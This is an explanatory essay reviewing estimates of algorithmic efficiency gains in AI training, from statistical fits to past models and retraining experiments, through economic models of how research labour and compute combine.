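By this method, 71% of the progress from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a 2016 design, came from algorithms and the rest from compute. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later and much larger model, 25% of the progress came from algorithms, 50% from compute and 25% from additional data. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and compute mattered about equally overall, but that compute mattered more in later years.

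Ho's 2024 study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar approach to text. The score was the loss, L, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in standard collections such as Wikipedia articles. Loss falls as a model gets more parameters, N, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and more training text, D:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Ho represented better methods by multiplying parameters N and data D by factors that grow exponentially with the date, as if a model of fixed size became larger each year. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Ho estimated from more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 that better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The switch to the Transformer cut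 the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

From 2014 to 2023, this pace amounts to a 22,000-fold gain from methods, though that figure is an extrapolation, and Ho notes that no gain of even 10,000-fold appears in the data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, accounting for 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. An analysis using Shapley values attributed a larger share to compute, between 60% and 95% depending on the models compared. Scaling accounted for 93% of the improvement from an early Transformer in 2018 to GPT-3.

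Ho also tried about 90 versions of the formula. A few let the returns to scale change over time, as they would if the benefit of many improvements depended on scale. These fitted almost as well as the preferred version, and the records were too sparse and noisy to show which was right.

### Current estimates

Predicting old Wikipedia articles is a poor measure of a model that people use to write software, and most newer benchmarks are too easy for the best models within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues got around this with the combined capability scores behind the ECI, drawn from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

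capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of a model's methods. They estimated k within the Llama families, whose average was 0.168, and then used it to work out b for every other model. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. So the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, though the estimates from the three families ranged from no gain at all to 50-fold.

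On the same scale, the best models gained 0.55 a year in total, so better methods at constant compute would account for a little over half of the progress.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, has a much higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least compute for their level of capability. On these lines, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. This includes gains from post-training, the training a model gets after its main run on text. According to Epoch AI, the median line gives 16-fold, and the post's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

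Epoch AI's review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training compute, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its writer admits that this guess might change from one day to the next. He is more confident that the true rate is at least several-fold a year, because different approaches are all consistent with rapid progress and individual cases support it. For example, comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

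Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their formula is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log(compute) + δ + ν + ε

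where y is the score, δ depends on the period of release, ν on the developer, and ε covers everything peculiar to the individual model. Shared progress cut the compute requirement 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, which is about 3.5-fold a year.

The differences between developers were much larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute 60 times as effectively as small developers did. Within the same company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. That gap equals about three years of shared progress at 3.5-fold a year, so the choice of models to include can easily affect the results more than the trend does.

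At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute and conclude that scale drives progress there. This conclusion depends heavily on which models represent the frontier. The best model in their records for the first period is Llama 2 70B, and the best for the last is GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times the compute. But OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2, in March 2023. Much of the 5,000-fold difference therefore reflects the gap in compute between Meta and OpenAI in 2023 rather than growth over time.

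A rough correction is to assume that compute grew fivefold a year, as in the earlier worked example, or about 13-fold in the 19 months between the two releases. Given the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, compute would then account for 56% of the combined logarithmic growth, compared with 81% if it had risen 5,000-fold.

The table converts all the estimates to the factor by which required compute falls each year. None of the underlying records runs past 2025.

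| Source | What it covers | Yearly factor | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet models | 2.5 | 1.4–10 |
| Ho | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only | 3.5 | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks, mostly since 2023 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | Overall guess | 10 | 2–50 |
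| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | – |

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The highest figures measure how quickly developers catch up with a result that someone has already achieved. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the smallest amount of compute that reached a score of 15% (after allowing for guessing) fell 50-fold among large developers over roughly two years, or about sevenfold a year. When small developers are included, the drop was 8,000-fold, or about 90-fold a year. Yet shared progress in the same data was only 3.5-fold a year.

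Catching up is easier than reaching a capability first, because the developer knows that the result is possible and can distil a larger model. The measure also counts only the most efficient of hundreds of models, even if that model did unusually well on one test. Epoch AI points out that distillation lowers the compute needed for an existing capability but doesn't let a developer reach a higher one with the largest training run so far. A catch-up rate is the right one for forecasting when a capability will need little compute, but it is probably much too fast for forecasting when a new capability will first appear.

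The estimated rate of progress also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months, or about three weeks. An old design may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a modern score, or may never reach it, so a demanding target makes nearly all progress look as if it came from better methods. Ho found smaller differences for text, with halving times ranging from 5.9 months to match GPT-2 to 14.9 months to match Megatron-LM, another 2019 model.

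With few models at each level of capability, a fitted line can also be implausibly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models would imply that efficiency improves 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold, per year. When Ho and colleagues fitted lines within narrow bands of capability, the yearly gains ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of 10-fold. They trust these figures less than their main estimate.

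Some of the measured gains may also come from developers tuning their models for the tests. A commenter in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thinks its estimate is too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained for benchmarks, but accepts that this doesn't affect its separate analysis of pre-training, the main run on text. Ho and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing benchmarks that laboratories report in their announcements with ones they don't. Capability scores were 0.12 higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Tuning for tests could therefore explain a small part of the measured gains, but hardly a sixfold fall in compute every year.

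Missing compute figures are a bigger problem. OpenAI has never published the compute used to train GPT-4.5, for instance, so any figure for it is an outside estimate. If the most efficient laboratories don't publish their compute, a trend fitted to the remaining models will miss the best methods and may understate progress. Omitting part of a recorded model's compute, such as that used for post-training, has the opposite effect, because the analyst attributes the gains from that compute to better methods.

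Reasoning models make this worse because much of their improvement comes from post-training, and there is too little public data to estimate a trend for it. Epoch AI found just one direct estimate of the yearly gain from post-training, a factor of three, which Anthropic gave as an informal guess without explaining it.

Several figures cluster around threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Ho's estimate, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and a threefold gain from the study *Price of Progress*. The last figure comes from the falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can become cheaper to use without becoming cheaper to train.

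Most of the formulas also assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at a given date, which the 60-fold differences between developers show is false. If the early records come mainly from weak laboratories and the later ones from strong laboratories, the change in which laboratories are included will look like progress. If the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, the formula will attribute some of the benefit of their methods to compute. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could make growth in efficiency as much as nine times slower than in one of its earlier papers, and calls the objection potentially devastating. Mertens and colleagues address part of the problem by estimating a separate effect for each large developer, but they treat that effect as constant over time, so a company that improves faster than its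 rivals still distorts the result.

### Separating date from compute

Even perfect records might not settle the matter, because the newest models have usually also been the largest. Suppose the best model of each year uses ten times the compute of the previous year's best and scores 10 points higher. Both compute and methods contribute a steady number of points:

score = 100 + k × log₁₀(compute) + m × years

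Suppose four models are trained a year apart, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and they score 100, 110, 120 and 130. If scores rise by k points for each tenfold increase in compute and by m points for each year of better methods, any k and m that add up to 10 fit these scores perfectly. But one year of better methods is worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(m/k), which is about 1.8 if k is 8 and m is 2, and 10,000 if k is 2 and m is 8.

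| Points per tenfold compute (k) | Points per year from methods (m) | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | none |
| 8 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 5 | 5 | 10× |
| 3 | 7 | 215× |

More years of the same pattern wouldn't help, since every row would fit them too, but a new, smaller model would. Suppose that in the third year somebody trains a model with only 10 units of compute, a hundredth of what the best model uses, and it scores 120. Then k and m must both be 5, and efficiency is growing tenfold a year.

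The estimate now depends almost entirely on one small model. It would be 1.8-fold if that model had scored 114, and 215-fold if it had scored 124. Small models are also the most likely to have been distilled from larger ones. If distillation added a few points to this model's score, the estimate would be far too high, and readers could not tell from the list.

The real records vary more than this, but the problem remains. Ho and colleagues estimated k from all their models at once, ignoring dates, and got a k of 0.22 and a yearly gain of 2.7-fold at the capability frontier. When they put date and compute into one regression, the gain was 20-fold, which implies a k of only about 0.12. The first approach overstates the return to compute because newer models also have better methods. The second has to separate the effects of date and compute, which rose together, and it can do so only by relying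 on models that depart from the trend.

Estimating k within families of models avoids both problems, so the sixfold figure is preferable to the other two. But the estimate is still uncertain, because it depends on which family is used. The Llama 2 models give a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a 20-fold one, and k may differ again for closed frontier models.

Ho's earlier study had similar difficulty separating better use of parameters from better use of data. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself. A larger estimate of one came with a smaller estimate of the other, so only the estimate of their combined effect on compute was reasonably stable.

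Even a clean split between gains from methods and gains from compute wouldn't show how much methods would have improved without more compute, because developing methods also takes compute. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever new methods would never have appeared if the price of compute had stayed constant, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error behind them. The objection is sound, although "most" is a guess.

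### How much of the gain comes from data

Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At tenfold a year, one of the faster estimates, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 has a different design, with specialised parts that handle different pieces of text and a changed form of attention, but the algorithms don't look different enough to explain a factor of a million.

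Epoch AI thinks that better data explains most of the progress, and that scale-dependent improvements are also important. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter the text, adjust the mixture, and add synthetic data, written by other models for the tasks that matter. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments where models learn by attempting tasks. The argument is strongest for synthetic data and distillation, which can pass on what a large model has learned at a small fraction of its training cost. Microsoft's Phi models are a well-known example, and this may help explain the company's 60-fold advantage in Mertens and colleagues' results.

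The records can't confirm this directly because Ho's formula counts both a better text collection and an algorithm that learns more from the same text as growth in effective data. In the central estimates, nearly all the progress comes from effective data, which doubles about every nine months, while effective parameters take more than a decade to double. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because small changes in the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

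All the image networks in Hernandez and Brown's comparison learned from the same ImageNet pictures, so better data could not have contributed to the 44-fold gain. That gain amounted to 1.7-fold a year, compared with roughly three- to tenfold a year for recent language models, whose developers were free to change the data. We would expect such a gap if data mattered a great deal, but the task, the period and the amount of investment also differed.

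Known cases of distillation don't explain the speed of these gains. Ho and colleagues found a sixfold yearly gain when they left out models they knew to be distilled, and about a fivefold gain when they included them. This check is limited because laboratories often don't disclose distillation, and by 2025 many models had probably been trained on some synthetic data. Epoch AI isn't convinced that either data or scale-dependence fully accounts for the numbers.

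If data is the main source of efficiency gains, those gains may be concentrated in the skills that developers pay to improve. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the gap between a company's more and less efficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers targeted mathematics. If so, an efficiency trend from such a test would be too optimistic for kinds of work on which nobody has collected much data.

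## Experiments that retrain models with old and new methods

Experiments can separate the effect of newer methods from that of more compute, which records of past models can't do. With a few chips, researchers can train an old design and a new one today, on the same text and with the same care, and count the operations each needs to reach a given score. Gundlach and colleagues did this with small language models to find out which inventions make up the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho estimated for 2012 to 2023.

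### Removing one innovation at a time

They began with *ablations*, in which an experimenter changes one part of a modern model back to its older form, retrains the model and measures how much more compute it needs to reach a target loss. If it needs twice as much, the newer part had doubled the efficiency of training. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and set the target loss at 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach.

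| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each attention step instead of after | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of standard layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Best instead of worst learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

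No single change to the normalisation, optimiser, position encoding or activation doubled efficiency. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the parameters during training, the position encoding gives the model the order of the words, and the activation is a simple function that the network applies between its larger calculations.

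Multiplying the gains from separate changes overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" that used the old activation, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the separate results gave a prediction that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They suggest that an old component may perform worse in a modern model than it did in an old one. However, the 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many training runs. Individual runs give 2.7, which would mean the four changes overlap much less.

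The modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as a design from before the Transformer. Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text), 1.68 for better ways of splitting text into pieces, and at most 3 for better data. Multiplying these four factors gives about 80, and Ho's estimate is 275 times as large.

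### A gain that grows with the training run

The missing factor could consist of many inventions that nobody tested. Gundlach and colleagues looked instead at whether the known ones become more valuable in larger runs. Their old design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. They trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, tuned the learning rates in the same way, and fitted this curve to the best results at each amount of compute C:

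loss = 1.9 + K × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of training can remove. K and α depend on the design, and α measures how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. If two designs have the same α, the better one reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the better one also has a higher α, that factor grows with scale.

The Retro Transformer had nearly the same α as the modern one, and changing the optimiser made little difference to α. The LSTM had a clearly lower α. In the first version of the paper, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM for a run of 10^15 FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a reply based on that version, puts the efficiency gain at 28-fold for 10^17 FLOP. The gain was therefore between four and five times as large with 100 times the compute, which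 means it grew roughly with the cube root of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues have since revised their figures. The table compares the two versions.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer over LSTM, loss of 5.3 | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Modern Transformer over LSTM, loss of 4.4 | 26× | 29× |
| Transformer over LSTM, 2017 compute | 91× | 77× |
| Early Transformer over LSTM, 2023 compute | 725× | 352× |
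| Chinchilla rebalancing, 2023 compute | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| All innovations counted, 2023 compute | 6,930× | 3,360× |

Only the first two rows fall within the range of the experiments. The others are extrapolations, and the last extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, a small error in α greatly changes the estimated gain. If, to use round numbers, α is 0.100 for the Transformer and 0.075 for the LSTM, the gain grows with the cube root of compute, so increasing compute by five orders of magnitude multiplies the gain by 46. If the LSTM's α were 0.080, the gain would be multiplied by 18, and if it were 0.070, by 139.

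The total is correspondingly uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues got totals from 485 to 35,860 when they varied the LSTM's α, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they varied it more widely. The finding that the gain grows with scale is therefore much firmer than any estimate of how large the gain is at the frontier.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers had spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They admit that a thorough search for better settings at every size might narrow the gap. They also used a plain LSTM, not a later variant. Without the Transformer, people would presumably have kept improving the LSTM as their budgets grew, so the plain version probably understates what the field would have had in 2023.

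### The Chinchilla correction

The other large item is a change in how developers divide compute between a model's size and its training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so for a given budget, a larger model has to learn from less text. In 2020, Kaplan and co-workers at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and co-workers at DeepMind found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as "Chinchilla scaling" after the model they trained. With 100 times the compute, a developer following this rule makes both the model and the text ten times larger, whereas under the older advice the model might become 30 times larger and the text only about three times larger.

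Kaplan and co-workers went wrong partly because their models were small and they left some parameters out of the count. Their error wasted little compute at the sizes they tested, where their rule nearly agrees with the Chinchilla rule, but it wasted more as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the wasted compute rather than measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla rule is correct and that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022, though for many models outsiders don't know which rule the developer used. Switching to the Chinchilla rule cuts compute by less than a factor of ten over much of the range that developers use.

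In the revised figures, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88% of the total gain by 2023, measured on a log scale. The first version estimated a 21,400-fold gain at the 2025 frontier, which it put at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The same two advances made up 91% of that gain, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.5.

These shares depend on what the total includes. Gundlach and colleagues left out better data and better text-splitting because they found the estimates too uncertain. Adding their upper figures for both raises the 2023 total from 3,360 to about 17,000, much closer to Ho's, and lowers the share of the two large items to 74%. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data themselves. One study they cite claims a tenfold gain for its own dataset, although most common collections of web text in that study were within a factor of three of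 each other. The retraining experiments therefore leave Epoch AI's view that better data explains most of the progress largely untested, and they do not cover reasoning models.

### The choice of baseline

When a method's gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose nobody invents anything for four years, and a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with about four times as much compute each time. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, by Gundlach and colleagues' calculation. It doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, because they treat the mixture-of-experts design as doubling efficiency at every scale. The table starts the first comparison at an arbitrary 100.

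| Years without a new method | Efficiency relative to an LSTM | Efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100× | 2× |
| 1 | 163× | 2× |
| 2 | 266× | 2× |
| 3 | 433× | 2× |
| 4 | 706× | 2× |

Both columns are right. An LSTM would need 706 times as much compute to match the last model, but no developer was going to train one. If chip supplies stopped growing, the figure would stay at 706, but a forecaster who knew only the first column might conclude that researchers are finding improvements worth 63% a year and would go on finding them.

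The statistical estimates can contain the same error. Compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so steadily that a gain that depends on compute looks like one that depends on time. The most useful baseline for a forecast is the method developers would otherwise use, which today is a recent Transformer.

Scale-dependence also means the shares of progress due to tools and hardware need not add up to 100%. If the Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 28-fold at 10^17 FLOP and grows with the cube root of compute, it reaches about 1,300-fold at 10^22 FLOP. The table shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match each result, as a multiple of the compute used in the small LSTM run.

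| | Run of 10^17 FLOP | Run of 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 100,000 |
| Transformer | 28 | 130 million |

The new design alone brings a factor of 28, and the extra compute alone a factor of 100,000. Their product is 2.8 million, and having both brings a further factor of 46. In logarithms, removing the growth in compute would have eliminated 82% of the total gain, and removing the Transformer 38%. These losses sum to 120% because both include the factor of 46. The SAT solvers showed the same pattern, but researchers ran all four combinations in that experiment, whereas the right-hand column here is an extrapolation.

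### Training to GPT-2's level

Cunningham and colleagues write that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which seems to contradict the finding of slow progress at small scale. They attribute the whole fall to better algorithms but give no source.

A 700-fold fall over seven years is about 2.6-fold a year. In the same paper, they summarise Gundlach and colleagues' results as gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At the small-scale rate, efficiency would have risen 17-fold in seven years, so the GPT-2 figure is about 40 times what that rate implies.

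The target makes the gap more surprising. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the figure of 700 can't include the move from LSTMs, which is by far the largest item in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Reaching a fixed loss also takes less compute each year, so the runs get smaller, and smaller runs should benefit least from scale-dependent methods.

Training time depends on the speed of the chips as well as the number of operations. If a new recipe needs 50 times fewer operations, and newer chips with better low-level code carry them out 14 times as fast, training time falls 700-fold but algorithmic efficiency rises only 50-fold. Cunningham and colleagues define efficiency by compute but suggest training time as a simple measure of it, without saying which chips the old and new runs used. Even on identical chips, better code shortens training without reducing the number of operations. Such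 speedups count in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as quickly as possible.

The blogger guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6 to the saving for Karpathy's nanochat, and low-level optimisation a factor of 2.5. If the same factors applied to the 700, the number of operations would have fallen about 47-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, not far from 1.5. This is only a rough check, because nanochat had to match test scores rather than a loss, and its saving was in money rather than time.

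For the period after the first Transformers, multiplying Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale gains by their estimates for mixture-of-experts, text-splitting and data gives between 13 and 27, which is still somewhat short of 47. But their list ends in 2023 and is far from complete, so the two findings probably don't conflict by much if a good part of the 700 comes from faster computing. If it is all saved compute, methods for small runs have improved much faster than Gundlach and colleagues believe. Counting the operations in a record-setting run would show how much of the 700 is saved compute.

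### Did growing compute shape the methods?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found methods for large runs because compute was growing, and the contest is also relevant to this idea. In an appendix, they imagine a world in which researchers know which design would lead to superintelligence but don't have enough compute to use it. They suggest we don't live in that world partly because people short of compute have no incentive to look for such a design and couldn't test it if they found it. Economists call this directed technical change, in which inventors work on whatever currently pays.

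We can't test this with historical data, because compute never stopped growing. The speedrun comes closer to a test, since its competitors all work on a small model. The improvements they keep finding suggest that small runs have some neglected potential. So far, AI agents seem to run out of easy improvements quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment in which agents working on the speedrun found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' gains cost more, at roughly $2,500 of labour for every 1% of extra speed, but their returns fell off much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so newer agents or a different set-up might do better.

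Forethought accepts the main finding and calculates what it implies for fixed compute. On the paper's first set of figures, efficiency along the compute frontier rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so without it the doubling time would be far longer.

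The first version of the paper reports a gain of only 20-fold at 10^18 FLOP and compares it with the larger, 32-fold improvement expected from ten years of Moore's law. But a total gain of 20-fold is hard to reconcile with a 28-fold gain from the Transformer alone at a tenth of the compute. Forethought's figure is more plausible and would put methods ahead of hardware even at 10^18 FLOP.

Forethought also thinks that the paper may understate scale-dependence. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the gain grew with compute. A commenter on a summary by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, suggests that older comparisons might be too low because mixture-of-experts models do best with much more text per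 active parameter than dense models, so testing both at the same ratio handicaps the mixture-of-experts models.

The same may be true of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers use to make reasoning models. The method rewards successful attempts, so a model too weak to succeed even occasionally has nothing to learn from. Forethought considers this suggestive but finds no conclusive evidence. Other methods may become less useful with scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering training text helps small runs but that with enough compute, no filtering is best. If that is right, part of the gain from better data at small scale would disappear at the frontier.

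People disagree about what would happen if compute stopped growing. Pessimists expect little further progress because past progress at fixed compute was slower than it looked. In the MIT FutureTech discussion, one commenter says that software alone would produce a "damp squib" rather than an explosion. Another replies that if two changes produced 91% of the progress, nobody can know what a third would do. Forethought develops this reply by arguing that each level of compute may make a new set of methods worth finding, and that researchers have explored only the sets available so far. If compute stopped growing at 10^32 FLOP, many good methods might remain undiscovered, even if few would have remained after a halt at 10^18.

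The first argument rests on measurements, and it should lower a forecast for a world in which compute stays near today's level. The second mostly widens the uncertainty, since nobody has evidence about methods that need training runs of 10^32 FLOP. Forethought applies the first argument to a proposed treaty that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so developers would soon be able to reach dangerous capabilities without exceeding the limit. If much of that fall came from ever larger runs, the limit would stay effective for longer.

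### Which methods can researchers find at small scale?

Compute may also be necessary for discovering a method. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) distinguishes *compute-independent* advances, which help at small scale and keep helping as models grow, from *compute-dependent* ones, which bring little benefit or even do harm at small scale and become useful only with a lot of compute.

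His team tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances (layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention) together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. Part of that gain may be in time rather than compute, since FlashAttention doesn't reduce the number of operations. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, gave no training gain at this size. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mostly on small models for which memory wasn't a constraint, and its value became clear only as models grew.

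Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, though nearly all of those his team found were the Transformer and its derivatives. He also discusses DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. He argues that the most important methods behind DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale, even though the comparison looks like a success for methods over hardware.

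The Transformer doesn't fit his definition of compute-dependence well. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, it was already six to eight times as efficient as an LSTM at the smallest scale, a larger gain than from any single change in their ablations. A researcher with very little compute would have noticed it. Since the Transformer could be discovered at small scale even though its advantage grew with scale, a forecast should consider a method's discovery separately from its value. A chip shortage might hardly affect the discovery of such a method but greatly reduce its value.

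Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer organisations can afford a frontier-scale run. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which he considers enough to reveal many compute-dependent methods without a full training run.

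Gundlach and colleagues' work supports Davidson to some extent. They detected the Transformer's higher α with models of fewer than 30 million parameters, by training several sizes and comparing the slopes. A test at one size would have shown only a constant advantage. But they knew which design to examine, and they tested only a handful of candidates. A laboratory choosing among hundreds of ideas can't do a careful series of runs for each, and some benefits, like the memory savings of multi-query attention, don't show up in a small model's loss. Larger experiments make the choice easier. As Forethought points out, even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale, because it might still be 100 times as efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a good one.

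## Economic models of how research labour and compute combine

Better-equipped researchers might make up for a shortage of experiments. If AI assistants let each researcher do the work of ten while the laboratory's experiment compute stayed the same, progress might become much faster, or the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists have long asked how well workers can substitute for machines in a factory, and people who study AI have borrowed two of their formulas.

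### Two formulas and one example

Let L be research labour, E experiment compute and R the research effort that results. All three are measured relative to today, so they start at 1. The *Cobb-Douglas* function is

R = L^a × E^(1−a)

where a is the weight on labour. If a is 0.55, each 1% of extra labour adds about 0.55% to research effort, however much labour there already is.

The *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function is

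R = [a × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer one limits research effort. At zero, research effort equals whichever input is smaller.

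Now let tools multiply labour tenfold, with weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. Cobb-Douglas gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times the research effort. With an elasticity of 0.5, the CES function simplifies to

R = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45/E)

which gives 1.98. This is like a project that spends 55% of its time on human work and 45% on experiments. Even instant human work leaves the 45%, so the project can never go more than 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times as fast. With an elasticity of zero, the tools bring no gain at all.

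| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 5.6× | 6.4× |
| 0.89 | 3.3× | 22× | 640× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.5× | 45× | none |
| 2.58 | 5.1× | 380× | none |

A tenfold improvement in tools multiplies research effort by between two and five for any elasticity of 0.5 or more. A thousandfold improvement multiplies it by between 2 and 380 over the same range of elasticities, so the elasticity matters most in forecasts about very powerful AI.

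The gain also depends on the weights. If compute's weight is two-thirds, tenfold labour gives only a 2.2-fold gain under Cobb-Douglas. The table also assumes that doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. The gain is smaller if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

Multiplying labour tenfold is itself difficult. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats research as a large set of tasks that can only partly replace one another. At the paper's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, an AI system that did half of them instantly and for free would raise research output at most sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. A tenfold gain would require it to do at least 59% of the tasks.

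### What laboratory budgets show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of four laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, a laboratory that wants to save money should respond by using a lot more compute per employee. If they are poor substitutes, it should change the mix very little. In symbols,

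ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. The slope of the line through the data is the elasticity.

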